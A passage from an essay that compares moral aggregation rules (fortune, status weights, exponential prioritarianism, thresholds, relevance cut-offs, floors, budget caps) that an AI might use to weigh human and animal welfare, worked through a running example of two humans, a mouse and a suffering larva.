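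McMahan admits that this standard faces objections that are hard to answer. If two babies have the same permanent impairment, one from birth and the other from later brain damage, only the second counts as unfortunate, which seems arbitrary. It is also unclear whether a being's potential includes what technology could add to its brain. This matters because a very capable AI might be able to enhance a mouse. If enhancement could raise the mouse's ceiling to 100, the contented mouse's fortune would drop from 0.75 to about 0.14, below human B's 0.3, merely because the AI had acquired a new ability.

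McMahan accepts that how fortunate someone is sometimes depends on comparisons with others, since nobody is unfortunate for being unable to fly when no other human can. Grau, in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, argues that McMahan should therefore accept species as a legitimate comparison group. *Overall Lifelong Fortune* argues that a later version of McMahan's standard fails for the same basic reason as the species norm. In law, *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach* (2026) favours basing animals' rights on their species and objects that theories based on sentience leave some humans without protection.

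Catia Faria's objection in the Practical Ethics post applies to every standard based on individual capacity. People with different mental capacities would have different claims even at the same level of welfare. Suppose an unusually gifted person can reach 150 instead of 100. At a welfare level of 80, that person's fortune is 0.72, compared with 0.9 for human A, so the AI would treat the gifted person as worse off. A designer could give everyone above some threshold of ability the same range, but Faria knows of no threshold that isn't arbitrary.

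Faria also objects that the interests of people with severe cognitive disabilities would count for less, and thinks this is especially unacceptable when their welfare is negative. Under the range formula, their interests count for less only when their welfare is above neutral. Suppose a person's range is −50 to 50. At a welfare of 40, that person's fortune is 0.9, compared with 0.7 for someone with the usual human range, so the AI would help the person with the usual range first. At −40, the fortunes are 0.1 and 0.3, so the AI would help the person with the narrower range first.

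### The larva at its floor

Most of the dispute over standards is about the ceiling, which doesn't affect the score of a being at its floor. The dying larva scores 0 whether its potential is that of a larva, an adult fly or an enhanced superfly. Easing its condition from −60 to −59 raises its fortune, and W, by less than 0.01. Curing human B raises B's fortune from 0.3 to 0.5 but leaves W at 0, so the AI still treats the larva.

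The formula can even produce this result where plain maximin avoided it. Suppose the larva's welfare can range only from −7 to 7, and it is dying at −7. Human B is by far the worst-off in absolute terms, so an AI that compares absolute levels cures human B. On relative levels, the larva scores 0 and human B scores 0.3, so the AI treats the larva. It would do the same if human B were at −99, with a fortune of 0.005, or if the larva's range ran only from −0.01 to 0.01.

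This happens because the formula involves division. When a range is symmetrical around neutral, fortune equals 1/2 + u/(2 × ceiling), where u is welfare. A small ceiling therefore makes positive welfare look better and negative welfare look worse, just as dividing by a low status does.

Measuring fortune also removes the main obstacle to the argument from numbers, that a human may be able to fall below the floor for ants. Fortune is relative to an individual's own range, so every species has the same floor, 0. If an ant is as likely as a human to be near the bottom of its range, the chance that the worst-off individual is human returns to about 1 in 2.4 million.

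Ants may be more likely than more complex animals to reach the bottom of their own range. Under the compression hypothesis that Fischer describes, simpler animals distinguish fewer grades of pain, so they would reach their worst grade more easily. A worm capable of only one faint unpleasant feeling would be at the bottom of its range whenever it had that feeling.

A designer could avoid this by using fortune only above neutral. The AI would leave negative levels as they are and scale positive ones so that everyone's ceiling is 100. The contented mouse would score 50, and a larva at −7 would stay at −7, so human B would be the worst off. This combination needs a zero point and would still put a larva at −60 first, but it deals with contented animals without giving priority to creatures that can barely suffer.

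The table compares the methods using the invented statuses and baselines from above. The last two rows show the same dying larva under alternative assumptions.

| Individual | Welfare level | Level × status | Level − baseline | Fortune | Fortune above neutral only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 80 | 80 | 30 | 0.9 | 80 |
| Human B | −40 | −40 | −90 | 0.3 | −40 |
| Mouse | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 50 |
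| Larva with a floor of −60 | −60 | −3 | −61 | 0 | −60 |
| Larva with a floor of −7 | −7 | −0.35 | −8 | 0 | −7 |

Status weights and baselines are the only adjustments that rank human B below the larva with a floor of −60. Under both, humans dominate the objective instead of suffering animals. Multiplying welfare by a status weight also lets contented animals dominate once nobody is suffering. Using fortune stops contented animals from dominating, but it lets suffering animals of any species dominate, however little that species can feel.

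McMahan has a second reason, besides fortune, for denying animals priority. He grants that some animals are very badly off even relative to their own capacities, but denies that we owe them special aid as a matter of justice, because they lack the capacities that justice requires. The larva therefore has no claim of justice to special aid. McMahan accepts that the same is true of people born with the most severe cognitive impairments, though he thinks beneficence still requires us to consider both.

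### Whether the weights are reverse-engineered

Critics of the hierarchy suspect that its defenders choose the weights to justify the priorities they already have. Kagan openly argues from the conclusion, giving mice a lower status because he finds it absurd to give them resources. Moral philosophers commonly count an unacceptable result against a theory, but this method is only as reliable as the judgement that the result is unacceptable. Here, the people making that judgement would have to give something up if they accepted the result.

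Crummett notes that Kagan calls our treatment of animals a moral horror and so presumably agrees that people tend to care too little about animals' interests. Lloyd suggests that people find it harder to imagine being a dog than being another human, and that the resulting lack of empathy is evidence of bias, not that the dog's pain matters less. Fischer similarly denies that a result favourable to animals is by itself a good reason to reject the assumptions that led to it.

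The charge is strongest against a designer who adjusts the numbers until humans come first. For human B to rank below the larva, the larva's status weight has to be below two thirds. The weight would have to be below one sixth if human B were at −10, and below one sixtieth if human B were at −1. The required weight therefore depends on how badly off the worst-off human is, which has nothing to do with the larva's mind.

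Kagan's position is more principled than that, because he accepts that beings with minds superior to ours would have a higher status than we do. If such a being had a status of 10 and a welfare of −5, it would score −50, and a maximin AI would help it before human B. If a designer would abandon status weights in that case, they are using the weights only to keep humans first.

The charge applies less well to fortune. Vallentyne did propose it to avoid the Problematic Conclusion, but McMahan arrived at it through cases of brain damage and disability, and accepted conclusions that he expected people with severely impaired relatives to find painful. Fortune is also poorly suited to keeping wild animals from coming first, since it puts a larva that can hardly suffer ahead of a person in agony.

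## Replacing maximin with a less absolute rule

Status weights, baselines and fortune change who counts as worst off, but the AI still gives that individual absolute priority. A designer could instead leave welfare levels unadjusted and give the worst-off a large but finite priority.

### A sum that favours the badly off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, without absolute priority for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the usual formula, which applies a function g to each individual's welfare and adds up the results. The function rises with welfare, but more and more slowly, so a unit of welfare adds more to the total when it goes to somebody lower down. The encyclopedia's worked examples use the square root for g. Negative numbers have no real square root, so that version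 can't score human B at −40 or the larva at −60. An exponential function can:

V(x) = −(sum over i in S of exp(−a × u_i(x)))

The AI chooses the outcome with the highest V, and the positive number a sets how much priority the worse off get. The larva is 20 units below human B, so a small change in welfare counts exp(20a) times as much for the larva as for B. That is about 7 times as much if a is 0.1 and 55 times if a is 0.2. The AI's ranking of outcomes approaches a ranking by total welfare as a approaches 0, and leximin as a grows. On a fixed list, V ranks outcomes the same way as the softened minimum behind the APPA training method.

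In the running example, the AI can either treat the larva, raising its welfare from −60 to −59, or cure human B, raising B's welfare from −40 to 0. If a is 0.1, treating the larva raises V by exp(6) − exp(5.9), or about 38, and curing human B raises it by exp(4) − exp(0), or about 54, so the AI cures human B. If a is 0.2, the gains are about 29,500 and 2,980, so the AI treats the larva. The switch comes at about a = 0.112, and the idea of priority for the worse off gives the designer no basis for choosing a value above or below that number.

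V does avoid several problems of a minimum. A fish dying out of the AI's reach contributes the same amount to V whatever the AI does, so the AI can ignore it. Adding 100 to every welfare level multiplies every term by the same number, so the ranking doesn't depend on where the zero is, although it does depend on the size of the unit. The designer can also easily account for doubt about sentience by multiplying each being's term by its probability of sentience. At a probability of 0.3, easing the larva's condition is worth about 11.5 instead of 38.

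The encyclopedia reports a theorem that supports rules of this general form. An impartial ranking must be prioritarian if it meets four conditions. It counts every gain in welfare as good. It also counts moving welfare from a better-off individual to a worse-off one as good when this narrows the gap between them. It doesn't depend on the welfare of individuals the choice doesn't affect, and an arbitrarily small change never reverses it.

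Leximin fails only the condition about small changes. The encyclopedia illustrates this failure with a patient called Darsh, who has the same serious chronic illness as a group of other people and also gets occasional tension headaches. One pill can either keep Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure the whole group. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill, however large the group is.

### How quickly the numbers take over

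At a = 0.1, the AI following the exponential rule prefers curing human B to raising one larva by one unit, but not to raising two larvae by one unit each. The table shows how many larvae the AI must be able to raise by one unit each before it prefers helping them to curing human B. The last column uses the larva that can't fall below −7.

| Strength of priority | Larvae at −60 | Larvae at −7 |
|---|---|---|
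| None (a plain sum) | 41 | 41 |
| a = 0.01 | 28 | 47 |
| a = 0.05 | 7 | 93 |
| a = 0.1 | 2 | 280 |
| a = 0.2 | 1 | 4,054 |
| a = 1 | 1 | about 340 trillion |

If the AI could raise a million larvae from −60 to −59 at a = 0.1, V would rise by about 38 million, compared with 54 for curing human B. Under maximin, no number of larvae at −7 could come before human B, but under V at a = 0.1 a few hundred are enough, and one field may hold that many. The softer rule therefore stops the worst-off from dominating the AI's choices but lets large populations dominate them instead.

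A higher value of a gives human B priority over crowds of mildly suffering insects, but brings back the original problem. At a = 1, improving a single larva's welfare by one unit from −60 outweighs curing 300 million people in human B's condition. A designer who thinks no insect can fall far below neutral could accept a fairly high a. If some insects can reach −60, no value of a gives humans priority over both a single larva and a crowd.

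The formula also needs a correction if the AI can change who exists. Every individual adds a negative number to V, even human A at 80, so preventing a happy life would count as a small improvement. The encyclopedia describes a version that subtracts the value of a fixed welfare level from each term. If that level is neutral welfare, each individual contributes 1 − exp(−a × u_i). Nobody can contribute more than 1, while the larva contributes about −402 at a = 0.1. It would take 403 lives like human A's to offset one dying larva, so an AI with this rule would still put preventing insect births far ahead of making room for more happy people.

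### Two tyrannies

In any prioritarian sum, enough small benefits outweigh a large one, so choosing a different function doesn't help. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden call this danger the tyranny of aggregation, where tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. The opposite danger is the tyranny of non-aggregation, where a tiny gain to the worst-off justifies substantial sacrifices by any number of others.

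If copying every individual the same number of times never changes a ranking, then anyone who rules out the tyranny of aggregation must provably accept maximin, and with it the tyranny of non-aggregation. Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) report in *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* that a majority of participants in their questionnaire study rejected both tyrannies.

Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, proves a related conflict without the condition about copies. In a small version of the argument, six individuals are badly off and 198 are well off. Under a protective principle, raising one badly off individual by 10 units justifies taking one unit from each of any number of well-off individuals. Under an aggregative principle, raising at least three individuals by 5 units each justifies taking one unit from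 one other individual.

The AI applies the protective principle once for each badly off individual, so the badly off gain 10 units each and the well-off lose 6 each. It then applies the aggregative principle 66 times, each time taking one unit from a badly off individual and giving 5 units each to a new group of three well-off individuals. In total, this second stage takes 11 units from each badly off individual and gives 5 to each well-off one. Every step counted as an improvement, yet all 204 individuals end up one unit worse off than at the start.

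A designer therefore has to weaken one of the principles. Fleurbaey and Tungodden suggested weighting individuals by rank. In the version that Sakamoto examines, the worst-off individual has a weight of 1, and each step up the ranking divides the weight by a fixed number such as 1.01. Sakamoto objects that in a population of 100 million, everyone above the lowest million would have almost no weight. Counting insects makes this far worse, because if a million larvae rank below human B, human B's weight is 1 divided by a number with more than 4,000 digits. The rule is then practically the same as leximin.

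### Priority only below a threshold

A designer could also limit priority to individuals whose lives are not good enough. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) argues for this with an example. Ten people are at 1 on a welfare scale that runs to 101, and 15,000 are at 98. The first unit of welfare above 1 has a moral weight of 100, and the weight drops by one with each further unit. Relieving the pain of the ten would raise each of them by 50 units, for a total weighted value of 37,750. Giving each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate would raise them by only one unit, but the total weighted value would be higher, at 45,000.

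Crisp also imagines offering fine wine either to rich people at 80 or to even richer people at 90, and sees no reason to favour the merely rich. Priority for the worse off must therefore stop at some threshold. Crisp puts it where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. Any nontrivial benefit to someone below the threshold comes before benefits to everyone above it. Among those below, Crisp weighs how badly off they are, how many there are and how much they would gain. Above the threshold, nobody has priority, and the AI could add up welfare. *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weaker version in which priority fades gradually to zero as individuals approach the threshold.

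Crisp's intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. Almost no wild animal has a life close to that. If the threshold is 50 on the running example's scale, the larva and human B fall below it, and so does the contented mouse, which can never rise above 10. As Crummett notes in discussing Kagan, a mouse's welfare falls far short of a baseline set for humans.

Crisp acknowledges this difficulty with an example in which the threshold is 5, a thousand people in considerable pain are at 6, and a contented dog is at 3. Painkillers would raise the people to 20, and better biscuits would raise the dog to 4. The principle requires giving the dog the biscuits, because only the dog is below the threshold. Crisp is willing to take this result seriously, because an impartial spectator wouldn't favour one species, and even reports feeling something like pity for contented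 animals. Crisp also mentions the alternative of tying compassion to fortune, but this would bring back the priority for creatures that can barely suffer.

If most wild animals are below the threshold, people above it get nothing as long as the AI can still do something worthwhile for any of those animals. The AI could also lower human A from 80 to 50 to help them. This is harsher than the exponential rule, under which a large enough gain to a well-off person can still outweigh a small gain to an animal. Human B would also be below the threshold, but the AI would weigh B's gains against those of quadrillions of ants in a weighted sum.

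Lowering the threshold to 0 removes the contented mouse and leaves only beings whose welfare is negative. The rule is then close to lexical negative utilitarianism with extra weight for severe suffering. Its result now depends largely on whether one unit counts as a "nontrivial" benefit to a larva. If it doesn't, the AI cures human B even when it could ease the suffering of a million larvae by one unit each. If it does, the larvae may well come first.

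### Benefits too small to count

Lohmar (2025), in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, asks when a small benefit to an animal can count against a large one to a human. Members of a low-welfare species have a welfare range several orders of magnitude narrower than ours. A species with less than 0.1 percent of our range qualifies. Lohmar measures welfare over a whole life, so an animal that can live for only three days would qualify even if its pain were as intense as ours. Lohmar asks whether any number of benefits to such animals could outweigh saving one human life.

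One argument holds that no number of benefits to low-welfare animals could outweigh saving a human life. Most people would save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, apparently because a headache is tiny compared with a life. But they would probably prevent enough cases of permanent paralysis instead of saving one life, because paralysis is a large enough harm to count. If no number of comparatively tiny benefits can outweigh a large one, and even the best thing we could do for a low-welfare animal is tiny by our standards, then human lives always come first.

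Lohmar rejects this argument by imagining a species whose welfare range is far larger than ours. Suppose we could either give one of its members a benefit a million times greater than the greatest possible human benefit, or give a billion humans the greatest benefit they can have. Helping the humans would do a thousand times more good in total. But each human benefit is tiny by comparison, so the argument implies that we should help the one superior being, which is surely wrong. This judgment is hard to dismiss as self-serving, since it only denies that other beings have absolute priority over us. Lohmar adds that sentient AI could one day be such a species.

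Lohmar finds it suspiciously convenient for a defender to say that human benefits are large in absolute terms while insect benefits are small. Members of the superior species would presumably set the threshold for a large benefit above our greatest goods.

Lohmar also gives two positive arguments, one of which is about fairness. In practice, we can nearly always use our resources to save human lives, for example by donating to charity. If one human life outweighed any number of benefits to insects, we should never help insects. We shouldn't even spend a minute letting a trapped bee out of a room, because enough saved minutes would add up to something significant for a human. Lohmar compares this to saving one healthy person instead of any number of disabled people whose lives contain less welfare, which would obviously be unfair.

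The other argument is based on empathy. An insect's life may be tiny by our standards, but it is all the insect has. If the insect could judge its own life, its greatest joy would be a highlight. Lohmar thinks it would be arrogant to treat the most important goods in another being's life as irrelevant whenever the most important goods in ours are at stake.

Both arguments support comparing each benefit with the welfare range of the individual who receives it. But this relative measure alone errs in the opposite direction. Suppose that curing a human's headache and saving a bee's life produce equal welfare. That amount is a tiny part of a human's welfare range but a large part of a bee's. Under the relative measure, we should save one bee rather than spare every human a headache.

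Lohmar therefore combines the two measures. One benefit is relevant to another if it is large enough by comparison, either in absolute terms or relative to its recipient's welfare range. Enough headaches can then outweigh a bee's life, and enough insect lives can outweigh a human life, but no number of headaches can outweigh a human life. Lohmar calls the conclusion very preliminary, and the arguments for it are suggestive at best. For instance, the argument from empathy supports the claim that a bee's life matters to the bee, but someone could accept that and still deny that bees' lives can ever outweigh a person's.

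### The larva under Lohmar's rule

Curing human B is worth 40 units, or 20 percent of a human range of 200. The table compares several benefits to a larva with that cure. It uses ranges at a moment, because the running example does.

| Larva's range | Benefit | Absolute size compared with the cure | Relative size compared with the cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| −60 to 60 | −60 to −59 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| −60 to 60 | −60 to 0 | 150% | 250% |
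| −7 to 7 | −7 to −6 | 2.5% | 36% |
| −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0 | 0.025% | 250% |

Lohmar doesn't say how large a benefit must be to count as relevant. If the cut-off is 10 percent, easing the larva's condition from −60 to −59 is irrelevant, and the AI cures human B even if it could instead ease a million larvae by that amount. The rule blocks both kinds of domination in that case, as Crisp's principle with a threshold of 0 does if one unit is a trivial benefit to a larva. But Lohmar's rule offers no protection if the AI could relieve the larvae completely. And if the AI adds up all relevant benefits, 4,001 larvae that can hardly feel anything would outweigh human B, because complete relief is half of each one's range.

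The third row is also odd because one unit is relevant for the larva with the narrow range but not for the larva in far worse pain. Lohmar allows extra weight for benefits to the worse off, which could correct this, but the designer would have to choose another number.

A cut-off can also make the rule rank options in a circle. Suppose the cut-off is 5 percent, everyone is human, and the AI can give 100 units to one person, 10 units each to 11 people, or one unit each to 120 people. The 11 people outweigh the one, because their gains are relevant and add up to 110. The 120 people outweigh the 11, because one unit is relevant to a gain of 10 and their gains add up to 120. But the one person outweighs the 120, because one unit is only 1 percent of 100, which is below the cut-off.

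The ranking is circular, and no numerical score can reproduce a circular ranking, so a designer can't write this rule as a quantity for the AI to maximise. Sakamoto describes several proposals in this tradition as nontransitive, including the one Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne make in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*. A designer could still use Lohmar's test to exclude irrelevant benefits before each decision, but the AI's choice would then depend on which options were available together.

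### Keeping maximin as one part of the objective

Someone who values what maximin does for the worst-off could keep it in a limited role by setting a protected floor. The AI then maximises total welfare, but only among outcomes in which nobody is below a certain level. Such floors worked for the chatbot users in the study by Wojtowicz and colleagues because some model could meet them. If wild animals are counted, no outcome meets a floor of −50, since some larva will be at −60 whatever the AI does. An AI told to get as close to the floor as possible follows maximin until every animal has reached −50. A floor of −61 can be met, but it gives the AI no special reason to help anyone above it.

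The designer could instead forbid the AI to push anybody below the floor. With a floor of −50, the AI could no longer lower human A from 80 to −58 to ease the larva's condition, but it could leave the larva to die. The rule would still forbid building the hospital if crushing one larva took it from −20 to −60, and nearly every building site contains insects. The rule would be workable if it protected only humans, or humans and some larger animals, but the designer would then have to decide again whose suffering counts.

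A softer floor adds up how far individuals fall short of it. Sakamoto's own proposal does this with the score

λ × (sum of u_i − θ for everyone below θ) + (1 − λ) × (average of all u_i)

where θ is the floor and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer adjusts to the population size. The rule protects the badly off from small gains to any number of well-off individuals. It also allows large gains to a big enough share of the population to outweigh a small loss to one individual.

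With θ at 10 and λ at 0.5, curing human B adds 25 to the score and easing the larva's condition adds about 0.6, so the AI cures human B. But if there are a million larvae and the AI can ease all their conditions, doing so adds about 500,000, while the cure adds about 20. The rule keeps the interests of the well-off from outweighing those of the badly off, but it doesn't keep the combined interests of many badly off larvae from outweighing human B's.

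A capped budget limits resources instead of outcomes. The AI might use leximin to allocate 1 percent of its resources among all sentient beings, and use the rest for human welfare. It would then cure human B with the larger share. An AI that controlled 20 trillion dollars a year would still spend 200 billion on the worst-off, enough to help one in every thousand of the world's ants once at a cent per ant. Long shots could use up no more than this 1 percent, and neither could a mistake about which creature fares worst. This limit is a considerable advantage because so little is known about insect suffering.

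But the cap doesn't limit side effects. Releasing a genetic change into a wild population could cost very little and affect everyone, and lowering human A to −58 might cost nothing. The designer would also have to limit how much the AI may harm others when it spends this money. The remaining 99 percent needs limits too, because if that money serves only humans, the AI could burn a million mice alive to raise human B by one unit.

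Bruers similarly combines principles, applying prioritarianism across species but letting a basic right and a tolerated degree of partiality override it. Combining principles this way means accepting that no single formula will settle everything, and the size of the cap is a political compromise. A fixed cap of 1 percent can't be right both if insects feel nothing and if quadrillions of them are in agony.

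### Whether the worse-off should have priority at all

Some utilitarians would drop the priority for the worse off. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Egalitarianism Is False* (2026) that it can make everyone's prospects worse. Suppose someone can have either 50 units of welfare for certain or a 50% chance of 101 units and otherwise none. The gamble is better for that person on average, but a prioritarian gives less weight to the units above 50 and may choose the certain 50.

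In another example, someone who can't remember their past was probably happy then, but may have been unhappy. They can choose a cake that arrives only if they were happy or one that arrives only if they were unhappy. A prioritarian who counts whole lives may prefer the second cake, even though it is less likely to arrive. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that people confuse welfare with things like money and bananas, which do become less valuable the more of them you have.

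An AI that scores only present welfare avoids the objection about memory, since a forgotten past wouldn't affect its ranking. The objection about gambles is more serious. According to the encyclopedia, the same conflict arises for every rule that prefers a more equal distribution of the same total. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people ends up at 80 and which at 20. Each person's expected welfare is 50, the same as if both were sure to get 50, but either result is unequal. Someone who prefers equality will reject the toss even though it lowers neither person's expected welfare. Utilitarians avoid the conflict only because they don't care how welfare is distributed, which many people find at least as hard to accept.

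Dropping priority for the worse off still wouldn't put humans first. Under a plain sum, human B outweighs one larva, but 41 larvae outweigh human B, whether the larvae are at −60 or −7. The change would only stop the AI from favouring larvae in the worst agony over those that suffer mildly.

The remaining option is to accept that animals often come first, as Pacheco Faria and Horta do. Horta adds that concern for the worse off gives us reasons to help animals that other views opposed to speciesism don't. That argument is about egalitarianism, but Animal Ethics observes that prioritarianism usually recommends the same things in practice. Lohmar gives us reason to distrust our reluctance to put animals first. We benefit from believing that humans come first, and because we can't really picture how many small animals there are, our intuitions may not register the numbers even when we know them.

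This position is much easier to defend with a finite priority than with maximin. Under a prioritarian sum with a = 0.1, it means easing the agony of two or more larvae instead of curing one sick person. Many people will still reject that, and they can test whether species is their reason by imagining humans at −60 in place of the larvae. Anyone who would ease those humans' agony before curing human B, but wouldn't do the same for the larvae, needs an argument from moral status or from doubt about what larvae feel.
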